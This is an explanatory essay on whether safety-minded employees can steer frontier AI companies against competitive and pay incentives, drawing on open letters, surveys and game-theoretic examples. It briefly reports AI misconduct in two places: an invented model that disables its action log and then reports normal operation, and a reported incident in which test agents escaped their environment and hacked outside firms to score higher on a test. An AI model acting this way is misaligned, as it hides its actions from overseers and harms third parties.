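# Can AI safety rely on well-intentioned people when institutional incentives pull the other way?

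## What does it mean to rely on well-intentioned people?

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable AI models. Many of their employees think the technology they are building could do enormous harm, possibly even cause human extinction, and in 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies said publicly that they wanted it developed safely. One hope for AI safety, the effort to prevent such harm, is that people like these will steer the companies they work for. But institutional incentives may prevent them from doing so. These are the rewards and penalties, such as revenue, promotion, equity, rivalry and political favour, that push an organisation and its members towards some choices regardless of what they privately prefer.

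A safety-minded insider is someone inside an institution who wants AI risk reduced even if that hurts the institution somewhat. Insiders can have any amount of power. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, has led its technical team on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that could do practically any cognitive task a human can. He talks to job applicants about the risks to see how they react, according to a 2023 profile in TIME. Lila Ibrahim, a senior executive at DeepMind, said that conversations with Legg made her worry about her children's future, and she told Fortune (2026) that the chance of AI causing human extinction is "not zero". Other insiders are researchers and policy staff in less senior roles. A few sit on boards. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor who also founded an AI security company, is on OpenAI's board and took questions in *Fireside Chat with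 Zico Kolter*.

### Why people who feared AI set out to build it

Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in early 2014. Elon Musk had also tried to buy it, and in 2015 he and Sam Altman set up OpenAI as a non-profit rival. OpenAI (2015) said it hoped to become an institution that would put a good outcome for all above its own self-interest. In 2021 seven OpenAI employees left and founded Anthropic. Several former employees told Nolan (2026), for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the seven thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and did not trust those leaders with such powerful technology. Some of her sources also mentioned personal conflict between Altman and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Hassabis's biographer Sebastian Mallaby said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series* that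 all the early labs began with people saying "we mustn't destroy humanity".

OpenAI's founders chose to build the technology they feared because of what they expected to happen if they didn't. Altman wrote to Musk in May 2015 that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was coming anyway, someone other than Google should develop it first. (The exchange is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of emails that became public largely through a lawsuit between the two men.) Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives a different reason, which is that some dangers may appear only in models near human level and some safety methods work only on large models, so anyone who wants to study them needs an institution that can train such models. The same document acknowledges that research done for safety's sake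 might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

Matuschak, in notes on *Anthropic*, finds this unpersuasive because the document never discusses the incentives of the founders, the funders, the employees or the company itself, all of whom stand to gain by going faster. This criticism is a little too harsh, since the document does warn that competitive races could lead corporations to deploy untrustworthy systems, and it promises outside evaluation of Anthropic's models. But a reader in 2023 had to rely mostly on the founders' intentions as a reason to believe Anthropic would resist that pressure when other corporations might not.

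### Three claims

The claim that AI safety can rely on well-intentioned people may mean any of three things, and refuting each requires different evidence.

The strong claim is that enough good people will make an institution act well. Musk came close to it when he told OpenAI's founding team that a company's output is "the vector sum of the people within it". A vector sum combines arrows laid end to end, so if most of them point the right way, the total does too. Musk was mainly talking about recruiting talent, and he added that the direction had to be right. But his description leaves out the company's structure, because it implies that every person affects where the company goes and that nothing else does.

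In *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, Kovarik lists ways that relying on well-intentioned people can go wrong. Managers can set up decision processes that favour certain views, or promote the people who hold them. They can fund safety teams in proportion to how much those teams increase profits. Employees can sort themselves into teams by belief, and those teams may then hardly talk to each other. Kovarik offers the list as an existence proof and says it may not describe what drives real AI companies. It is enough to refute the claim that good people always suffice, but not to estimate how often they fail.

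The moderate claim is that safety-minded insiders improve an institution's decisions at the margin. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) considers an irresponsible AI company where only about ten staff would work hard, on a minimal budget, to reduce the risk that its systems pursue goals nobody intended. He argues that ten such people are much better than none, provided they are really thoughtful about it, and that sympathetic researchers elsewhere could multiply what they achieve. The argument requires only that the company behave less badly than it would have without them. This makes the moderate claim easier to believe than the strong one, but also harder to test, because nobody can observe the same company without those ten people.

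The conditional claim is that insiders help only when they hold certain powers. The main one is a decision right, which is formal authority to make, delay or veto a decision rather than just advise on it. Altman proposed something like this for OpenAI in November 2015, when he suggested a bylaw requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. He wanted the researchers' contracts to mention it. His sketch from that June had also made researchers' financial gains independent of what they built, to reduce their conflict of interest. So, at least on paper, the founders were not counting on character alone. The essay *Carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard* similarly argues that it matters whether the leaders and best researchers at AI companies sincerely care about existential safety, but that other things have to be in place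 as well.

Decision rights can be spread very unevenly among people who agree. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing with which it went public, gives a trust of financially disinterested trustees the power to elect most of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders gets 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. Employees, of whom there are now more than 5,000, can vote only on certain limited matters, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. A trustee, a founder and a junior researcher at Anthropic could hold identical views about AI risk and have very different means of acting on them. (Nor does a power on paper always work in use, as OpenAI's board found when it removed Altman in 2023 and had him back within days.)

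The strong claim could be false and the other two true. Good people would then do some good, mostly where they had the authority to do it.

### From a concern to a decision

For a person's concern to lead to a safer outcome, they have to voice it, someone with the authority to make the decision has to hear it, the decision has to change, and the change has to last.

In an invented case, a company plans to release a new model on a Thursday, and the model will work unattended inside customers' software. Ana, a researcher on the testing team, finds that in a few runs the model switched off the log of its actions and then reported that everything had gone normally. She thinks the company should delay the release by eight weeks to find out why.

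The chain can break before anyone speaks up. Ana might have run a different test and never seen the odd runs, or dismissed a few among thousands as noise. She wants the model to be safe, and it is comfortable to believe that it already is. If she does worry, she has to tell colleagues who have been working towards Thursday for months, and she may assume that someone more senior has already raised the problem.

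Suppose she writes a memo. Her manager condenses it into one line of the launch summary, "logging issue, fix planned", and the executive who could postpone the release reads the line but never sees the memo. Nobody has acted in bad faith. Two comments on *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* give some reason to think that real concerns get lost at about this point, after someone has raised them. One commenter, discussing OpenAI, wrote that most of the people worried about existential risk who left had felt sidelined or unhappy and chose to go, though this is one person's impression. Another suspected that anyone who worked only on such risks would lose resources or be out of a job.

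Now suppose the executive reads the memo and believes it. But a rival is about to launch, and the company could lose its largest customers if it waits eight weeks, so the executive releases the model on Thursday anyway and orders some extra monitoring. According to a *Book review* of Mallaby's biography, OpenAI dropped its usual caution and rushed to release ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch something similar.

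Suppose instead that the executive does postpone. Ana finds the fault, and the company adopts a rule against releasing any model with unexplained gaps in its logs. Two years later, Ana and the executive have both moved on. Their successors find that the rule slows them down and grant an exception, which soon becomes normal practice. Something similar happened to Demis Hassabis. When he joined Google, he obtained a pledge that it would never use DeepMind's AI for military or weapons purposes. TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* reports that ten years later the pledge was gone and militaries were buying Google services that included DeepMind's AI.

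Some made-up odds show why good intentions can be plentiful and still achieve little. Suppose that Ana speaks up with probability 0.8, that her concern then reaches the executive with probability 0.5, and that it changes the executive's mind with probability 0.4. Her chance of turning round a release that would otherwise go ahead is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16, before anyone asks whether the change will last. If the company hires ten more people like Ana, it becomes nearly certain that somebody will speak, yet the chance rises only to 0.20, because the other two numbers belong to the reporting line and the executive. (This treats eleven memos as no harder to ignore than one. If eleven people together can change what the executive has to reckon with, numbers matter a good deal more.)

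### Why influence is hard to see

A person's influence on a decision is the difference between what happens and what would have happened without them. Someone can be present and right without having any influence. The comparison has to account for whoever would have filled the post instead, and the difference can be negative. When DeepMind tried to lure away OpenAI's first recruits in December 2015, Altman told Musk that the recruits were cheerfully saying DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. Good intentions helped OpenAI hire, and so helped add another strong competitor to the field.

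Suppose that with an average replacement in Ana's job, the company would postpone 30 out of 100 such releases. Ana changes the decision on 16% of the other 70, which is about 11 more. The company therefore postpones about 41 in 100 with her, so her influence is 11 percentage points. An outsider sees only one release and can't see what the company would have done with a replacement. If that release is postponed, there is a nearly three in four chance that it would have been postponed anyway.

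Evidence from real companies is also lopsided, because successes tend to attract little attention. Anthropic trained a first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and, by its own account, decided to use it for safety research and not to release it at that stage. Someone may have had to argue for that decision, or no argument may have been needed. Anthropic published the account about a year later, in a document setting out its views on safety. The effect of holding Claude back is even less clear, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

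Resignations, by contrast, can be named and dated. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that, by former colleague Daniel Kokotajlo's count, nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI left within several months in 2024. Nolan writes that the researcher Jacob Coxon made headlines around the world when he quit Anthropic over safety in September 2026. Such departures show that people were unhappy enough to leave, but not how many decisions they had changed beforehand or what the colleagues who stayed were doing at the time.

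Companies also describe their own motives and choose what to publish. In 2024, during its dispute with Musk, OpenAI published some of the founders' emails. Its summary quotes Musk objecting in November 2015 that the proposed structure "doesn't seem optimal" and preferring an ordinary corporation with a non-profit alongside. Between the two quotations, an ellipsis replaces his reason, which was that paying researchers a non-profit salary plus stock from Altman's start-up investment firm "muddies the alignment of incentives", though OpenAI did reprint the email below the summary. The founding announcement also exists in two versions. In the copy in Conn (2015), *OpenAI Announced*, dated the day of the launch, the founders hope to see AI distributed as broadly "as is possible safely". The copy on OpenAI's own site reads "as possible". The difference may be an accident of drafting, but it is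 a reason not to rely too heavily on a company's account of what its founders meant.

The critics are no better able to tell what would have happened without these people. A spokesperson for Anthropic told Nolan that the company had sought to create a "race to the top on safety", while Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told her that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Neither statement shows what the safety-minded people at Anthropic have changed.

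It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and take a bad outcome as proof that insiders had no effect. In Ana's company, 59 releases in 100 still go out on time. Someone who looked at only one of these would be right that the safety researcher had made no difference to that release, but wrong to conclude that she makes no difference overall. Insiders may also make a bad decision less bad, as when the executive ships on Thursday but adds the monitoring. Hassabis's pledge may have kept DeepMind's systems out of military work for some years before Google gave it up.

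## How many insiders share the concern, and why is agreement not enough?

In Ana's company, adding more worried people did little good unless they could act together. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of real frontier AI companies did so at least to the extent of signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July. They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, that there was "a real risk" that capabilities would then grow faster than anyone could understand or control, and that the world might need a way to buy time.

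A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

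The signatories asked for one thing: that the US government back an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. The signatories said companies could not simply do this themselves because each company, and each country, was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

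Some of the signatories run the companies or lead their research. They include Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads Google's work on AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

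### How large a share signed

*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day. The statement's website showed 1,171 soon afterwards, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) recorded 1,324 by 2 August. Fortune (2026) still reported "more than 1,300" in September, so few people seem to have signed after the first week.

The number of signatures was large for an open letter but small relative to the companies' workforces. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* includes figures from Andrew Trask, who divided the signatures on the first evening by the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn. He got 546 of 5,567 at Anthropic (9.8%), 350 of 10,473 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 of 10,219 at Google DeepMind (1.9%), or about one employee in 24 across the three companies.

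The percentages are rough. Anthropic had only about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (EconoTimes, 2026). Because it had been growing fast, LinkedIn probably overstated its size in July, and its true share was probably somewhat above a tenth. Google DeepMind's share is probably overstated, because the copy of the list saved on the first day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes at least one person from Google's cloud business, who would not belong in a count of DeepMind's staff.

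Some people may have agreed with the statement but not signed because they did not hear about it in time or because they avoid petitions. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior staff, and the best-known people signed at a far higher rate than employees in general. The shares who signed are best read as a minimum for how many people would support a mild request, and they are weak evidence of how many would support a stronger one.

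### What a signature costs

The request was very mild. As Stan points out, the signatories asked only that a later pause or slowdown be made possible, not that anyone pause or slow down now. They did not promise to do anything themselves or ask their employers to promise anything, and the request does not use the word "extinction".

Mowshowitz considers this skilful drafting, because people who disagree about how bad the danger is, or whether it is time to act, could all sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about extinction from AI, went through the text clause by clause and found it much too soft. If engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of destroying civilisation, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin a joint statement with the better commutes it might bring.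 Both men think the vague wording brought in signatures, but Soares is more troubled by the compromise. The vagueness also makes it hard to count worried insiders, because a person who expects catastrophe and a person who merely likes contingency plans would sign the same sentence.

An earlier statement that asked for more drew far fewer signatures from insiders. In October 2025 a public appeal called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that six current employees of Anthropic, four of OpenAI and five of Google DeepMind had signed, but none of the three companies' leaders had. On its first day *Pacing the Frontier* drew 1,054 people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, by akrolsmir's count, about 70 times as many. Concern had certainly grown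 in those nine months, and the Hugging Face incident must have contributed, but it is hard to believe that concern had grown seventyfold. Most of the difference probably came from the milder request and the bosses' approval.

Once the chief executive has signed a letter, a junior employee risks very little by signing too, so the signature is weaker evidence of what that employee would do at greater personal risk. Suppose that 50 people in a company of 1,000 would refuse to work on a release they thought unsafe. If signing is risky, perhaps 40 of them sign, along with 10 others, so four in five signatories would refuse. Suppose the chief executive then signs, and the total rises to all 50 plus 450 others. The letter now has ten times as many names, but only one in ten signatories would refuse.

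Signing carried risks for some people, though. Of the 1,134 people on the first-day list, 267 withheld their names and gave only their employer. They may have been worried about future employers, the press or angry strangers as much as their managers. Signing may also have taken more courage at Meta than at Anthropic. Meta had not endorsed the statement, and 62 people there signed on the first day.

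Companies can also endorse a statement without committing to act on it. Around the same time, OpenAI signed a letter led by Microsoft in defence of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Axios lists such models among the obstacles to a slowdown, because no single company or government can control the advanced capabilities they provide. A company could hold both positions without contradicting itself, but it would eventually have to decide what to do when they conflict. OpenAI could sign both letters without saying what it would do then.

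### What employees believe

A survey would be a better guide to belief than a list of signatures, but the large surveys cover AI researchers in general rather than the staff of frontier AI companies. They also seem at first to contradict each other.

In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Some very high answers pulled up the mean. But when O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked 4,260 researchers to name the one thing that worried them most, only 3% named existential risk. Another 4% named alignment and control, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.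 The most common answer was malicious use, at 11%. Most of the researchers (87%) thought AI's benefits equalled or outweighed its risks.

These results are compatible. Someone who puts a 5% chance on extinction this century, and who sees fake videos every morning, might well write "misinformation" when asked for only one worry. O'Donovan and colleagues object to the earlier kind of survey because asking for a probability treats researchers as if they had special access to the future and hides how uncertain they are. That is a reasonable complaint, but their own question can't distinguish someone who dismisses extinction from someone who ranks it second. Their survey is also weak evidence about Anthropic or OpenAI in late 2026, because it ran in the summer of 2024, about 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and only about one in twenty of the people invited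 completed it.

The evidence for those companies is mostly testimony. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, discussed his colleagues in comments under Kovarik's post about responsible employees and irresponsible companies. He wrote that most people see their job as just a job and don't have strong beliefs about where the thing they are working on is heading. They care about money, pleasant co-workers and their families. He added that OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year he had been there, and that new arrivals brought the habits of Google or Amazon. Gao himself signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and when he did, he compared the race to build AI that improves itself to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction".

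Some people at Anthropic sound alarmed. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team there, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the odds of that within ten years above 10%, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported. After Jacob Coxon's resignation, The Washington Times (2026) quoted Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks, who wrote that many staff at AI developers "desperately want to slow down" and that more senior people generally worry more.

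Both accounts could be right. Gao was describing the typical employee of a company that had grown very quickly, while Marks was describing "many" people, with the worry concentrated near the top. The signatures fit this, since many chief scientists signed but only a small share of OpenAI's staff did. The best guess is that strong concern about extinction belongs to a minority, larger at Anthropic than elsewhere and unusually senior, while most other employees are mildly concerned or haven't thought much about it. Qureshi, summarising one interviewer's off-the-record conversations with researchers at frontier companies, also mentions a small group who are indifferent to a future in which AIs run things, or even prefer it.

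By November, the concern was about particular systems. Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. She had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models. Researchers and other employees told her they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and pointed to a delay in training a recent model to allow for more security. Interviews with some two dozen people, out of perhaps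 15,000 at the two companies, can't establish what most staff think, and people who talk to reporters are probably unhappier than average. But these people were talking about models that already existed, and they doubted whether their own bosses would act.

### Why people who agree may still do nothing

Marks says that senior people worry most, but Mills's sources say that executives are out of touch. One account may be wrong, or the two may refer to different executives. Or the executives may be frightened without the staff knowing. Coxon claimed this when he resigned, writing that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, "but I hear the same people express fear privately".

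Suppose, then, that all hundred people who have to work on Thursday's release at Ana's company would prefer to wait eight weeks. Each values the delay at 10 points. Anyone who refuses to work on the release loses 4 points, in bonus and goodwill. The company can cover for 29 refusals, but a thirtieth would force it to postpone.

Everyone is better off if all hundred refuse than if nobody does, because each ends up with 10 − 4 = 6 points instead of zero. But if Ana refuses alone, she loses 4 points and the model goes out on Thursday anyway. And if she expects fifty others to refuse, she will get her delay without joining them. Her refusal changes the outcome only if exactly 29 others refuse, so it is worth losing 4 points only if she thinks the chance of that is at least 4/10, or 40%. If her colleagues decide independently and are all equally likely to refuse, that chance peaks at about 9%,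 when each refuses with a probability of about 0.29. Even then, Ana would have to value the delay at about 45 points, rather than 10, for refusing to make sense.

This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if enough people acted together, but each person loses by acting alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes AI developers who fear catastrophe as stuck in one. But this can't fully explain what individual employees do. Someone who thinks a release might help to kill everyone should value a delay at far more than 45 points, so even a small chance of causing one would justify acting alone. Those who keep working may expect a delay at their own company to hand the lead to a worse company. In that case, the collective action problem is among companies that can't rely on each other, rather than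 among employees.

Ana also has to guess what her colleagues would do, and all she can see is that they are working hard for Thursday. She is working hard too, even though she doesn't approve, but she may still take their work as a sign of approval. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, where most people privately hold a view and each wrongly believes that the others don't. In a 1993 study by Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller, Princeton students said that, on average, they were less comfortable with the drinking on campus than they believed the typical student was. In Ana's company, 80 people out of 100 might want to wait while each supposes that only 20 do, so nobody would expect to find 29 companions.

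People can also cause this ignorance by hiding what they think. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for publicly expressing a preference you don't hold to avoid the consequences of expressing your real one. He used it to explain why the collapse of communist governments in Eastern Europe in 1989 surprised nearly everyone, including the governments' opponents. So many people had pretended to support those governments that nobody knew how few really did. Coxon's executives would be a mild example, and perhaps the 267 anonymous signatories are too. The pressure can also run the other way, since an employee who isn't worried might sign a statement of concern to fit in if their chief executive has signed it.

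How much of this goes on inside AI companies is uncertain. *Pacing the Frontier* did surprise some people who know them well. Mowshowitz, who writes about the companies, called it strong evidence that support was greater than he and others had thought. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said he was glad that the view was a consensus across the companies. But Gao was sceptical that anything was being suppressed. He argued that no taboo is needed to explain why people don't settle deep philosophical disagreements with their co-workers. If he is right about most of OpenAI, the silence there reflects employees' views fairly accurately, and there is no hidden majority who share the concern.

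### How one person's threshold can decide the outcome

Knowing everyone's opinions perfectly wouldn't be enough to predict what they will do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed why in a 1978 paper, *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. He gave each person in a crowd a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins in.

Granovetter's example has 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without waiting for anyone. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 people riot. Granovetter then changed the threshold of 1 to 2. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody else is willing to join after seeing only one rioter, so the riot ends there. The average threshold has risen from 49.5 to 49.51, and the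 number of rioters has fallen from 100 to 1.

The same arithmetic applies if the hundred people work for Ana's company and the act is refusing to work on the release. Ana has threshold 0, so she refuses without waiting for anyone else. Ben has threshold 1, so he refuses once she does. A third colleague follows, and the refusals spread until nobody is left to ship the model. A second company is identical except that Ben has just taken out a mortgage and would refuse only after two other people had. Ana refuses alone, and the model ships. A survey would show no difference between the two companies, since all 200 people want to wait.

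One more person like Ana would raise the number of refusals in the second company from one to a hundred. If someone who refuses unconditionally replaced its most reluctant employee, whose threshold is 99, two people would refuse at the start. That is enough for Ben and the other employee with threshold 2, which makes four, and the rest follow. In another company, where everyone except Ana needs to see at least ten refusals, the same newcomer would add only one. A single safety-minded insider can therefore have an enormous influence or almost none, depending on colleagues' thresholds, which nobody has measured. Hiring and attrition matter partly because a manager might be able to prevent all the refusals just by moving Ana to another project or never hiring her.

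In a real company, people see what only a few of their colleagues do, and their thresholds change with the case. Those thresholds are also very unlikely to run from 0 to 99 without a gap, and a gap near the bottom stops a refusal from spreading. So the model gives some reason to expect that most refusals will stay small even where concern is widespread, with an occasional large one that surprises everyone.

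### What an open letter changes

Open letters are a good remedy for pluralistic ignorance because they create common knowledge: everyone knows a fact, knows that the others know it, and so on. Ana can learn in a private conversation that Ben is worried, but neither of them learns what the rest of the company knows. When the names are public, each signatory can see the others and assume that they see the same list. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, gave this as his reason for signing, writing that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

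In February 2026, more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's refusal to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), they wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear the other would give in, and that this could work only while employees did not know where the others stood.

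But the thresholds in Granovetter's model count people who have acted. Ana could learn from *Pacing the Frontier* that hundreds of her colleagues want governments to be able to slow AI development one day, but not whether any of them would refuse to work on Thursday's release. If Ben needs to see two people refuse, the 1,324 signatures don't count towards those two. They might lower his threshold, because he now knows that colleagues who keep working will at least sympathise with him, and in the second company lowering it by one would be enough. The number of signatures doesn't show whether the statement had this effect in any real company. Coxon signed it on the first day and resigned six weeks later. Hubinger, who had also signed, and Marks publicly agreed with his warning but did not resign.

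The value of common knowledge between companies depends on what each would do if its rivals slowed down. Axios calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each company would do best by racing ahead even if all the others slowed, so only enforcement would help, and learning that its rivals are worried would not. But each company may prefer to slow down if the others do too. Then the obstacle is trust, and a public declaration, plus some way of checking on each other, could help a lot. *Pacing the Frontier* fits either case, since its signatories say only that slowing down alone isn't viable for anyone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) likewise describes executives and researchers who want governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October filing to mean that it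 won't pace the frontier by itself. So its chief executive's signature did not commit Anthropic to slowing down first, and he had never said that it would.

Employees could sign a letter promising to refuse work on any release that had failed an agreed safety test, if at least 29 colleagues promised the same. Nobody in Ana's company would then have to go first, because the pledge would bind no one until 30 people had signed, which is enough people to postpone the release. The signatories would still have to keep their word once their bonuses were at stake, and the company could start looking for replacements as soon as it heard about the pledge.

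## How do hiring, rewards and division of labour weaken individual concern?

A pledge to refuse unsafe work can succeed only if enough people know about a danger, think it serious and are in a position to act on it. The number of such people in a company depends partly on how its managers run it. In *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, Kovarik argues that ordinary business practices can lead a company to take a risk that every one of its employees would rather avoid, even if nobody plans it.

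His example gives an AI company two options. Option A has a 10% chance of destroying the world and otherwise changes nothing. Under Option B, the company is certain to lose a fifth of its market share. Suppose the company is worth $100 billion and its value moves in line with its market share. Option B then costs $20 billion. Option A costs only $10 billion on average, because the company can't lose more than its full value, whether it goes bankrupt or the world ends. A company that cared only about money would choose A at any risk below 20%. Its employees would presumably choose B, because they have much more to lose than the company does.

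Kovarik expects most of the practices that override employees' wishes to arise without ill intent, because companies compete and the practices that help profits tend to survive. He acknowledges that other forces push companies towards a stated mission or towards doing good, and he does not rule out that the overall effect favours responsible behaviour. But he expects the pull of profit to be stronger where competition is fiercer and more money is at stake, which fairly describes frontier AI companies.

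Richard Ngo, who used to research alignment and governance at DeepMind and OpenAI, disagreed with this framing. Kovarik conceded that Ngo had made some good points and recommended his essay *Power Lies Trembling*, which is about power within countries but probably applies to companies too. The essay draws on Kuran's work on preference falsification and treats power as largely a matter of what people expect one another to do. On this view, staff go along with a company because they expect everyone else to, not because the company has interests of its own that overrule theirs. That could make the problem less lasting, because expectations can collapse within weeks, as they did in Eastern Europe in 1989, while a company's need for revenue persists. But both could be at work, and Kovarik still thinks the mechanisms he describes are relevant.

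### Who joins and who leaves

Hiring is the simplest of those mechanisms. Suppose the true risk of a project is 10%, and three equally careful applicants estimate it at 2%, 10% and 18%. Their average is right, but only the first applicant is willing to work on the project, so everyone the company hires sincerely believes the risk is 2%. The company hasn't had to persuade or silence anybody. This is a selection effect, a change in an organisation's views that comes from who joins, rises and leaves, not from anyone changing their mind.

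Growth can have a similar effect. Suppose Ana's company has 1,000 staff, and 300 of them share her concern. Each year 20% of the concerned staff and 10% of the others leave, and the company then hires enough people to have double the staff it had at the start of the year. One recruit in ten is concerned. In the first year 60 concerned people and 70 others leave, and the company hires 1,130 people, of whom 113 are concerned. It now has 353 concerned staff out of 2,000, or 17.7%. After a second year it has about 506 out of 4,000, or 12.6%.

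The company could truthfully say that it employs more concerned people than ever, but a meeting of ten now includes little more than one of them on average, down from three. If 30 refusals would still postpone a release, joint action is easier with 506 concerned people than it was with 300, but it is harder if the company can now cover for four times as many refusals.

Resignations explain little of the fall in this example, though they attract most of the attention. Recruits' views matter more, because recruits soon make up most of a company that doubles in size every year. If concerned employees left no faster than anyone else, their share would still drop to about 14%. If they left at twice the rate of the others but made up 30% of recruits, it would fall only to 28.5%.

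Leo Gao reported that OpenAI was also doubling every year, and his comments under Kovarik's post suggest that the rest of the example is plausible. He called selective hiring "very real" and said that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI. He added that employees who care a lot about it often become very stressed and leave largely for that reason, while he thinks hardly anyone is dismissed for caring. So applicants and employees do most of the selecting. Gao offered all this as a guess, and without figures on what recruits believe, it is hard to tell how closely any company resembles Ana's.

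Selection can also favour worried people. Shane Legg raises the risks with job applicants, which could bring more worried people into DeepMind, depending on how he uses their reactions. A worried person who leaves one company may well join another. Anthropic began with such departures, and the share of its staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* was about three times OpenAI's. When a worried person moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, they remain in the industry, but OpenAI may have needed them more than Anthropic does.

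### What pay and promotion reward

The people who stay still have to decide how to spend their time. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described how pay affects this in a 1991 paper, *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. In a simple version of their model, a worker has two tasks and earns

w = F + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

where w is total pay, F is a fixed salary, x₁ and x₂ are the measured results of the two tasks, and b₁ and b₂ are the bonuses for each unit of result. Each measured result is the worker's effort plus luck, and the employer can't tell them apart. If the second task is very hard to measure, x₂ is nearly all luck, and a bonus based on it would make pay a lottery. The employer therefore sets b₂ close to zero. But workers have limited time, so the bonus for the first task draws effort away from the second. Holmström and Milgrom mention teachers, who might neglect curiosity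 and creative thinking if their pay depended on pupils' test scores.

Suppose Ana divides a 40-hour week between building features, which her company can count, and looking for rare failures, which it can't. She cares about finding failures, so the first 10 hours of looking are worth $60 an hour to her, and the next 10 are worth $30 an hour. She sees no point in looking for longer than that. On a plain salary, she spends 20 hours looking and 20 building. If the company introduces a bonus worth $40 for each hour of building, she cares just as much about safety but cuts her search to 10 hours. If the bonus is worth $80, she stops searching, though her concern is still the same.

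A company that wants its staff to do something it can't measure may therefore do best to pay small bonuses, or none, for their other work. Altman's early sketch for OpenAI would have done this by making researchers' financial gains independent of what they built. Promotion is harder to fix than pay, because whoever decides whom to promote will tend to go by what they can see.

*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 product managers, mostly in the American technology industry, and a survey of 303 people in product jobs in several countries about their use of generative AI. Product managers decide what a software team builds and get it ready for release. One interviewee said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff", so anyone whose product is held back can't get promoted.

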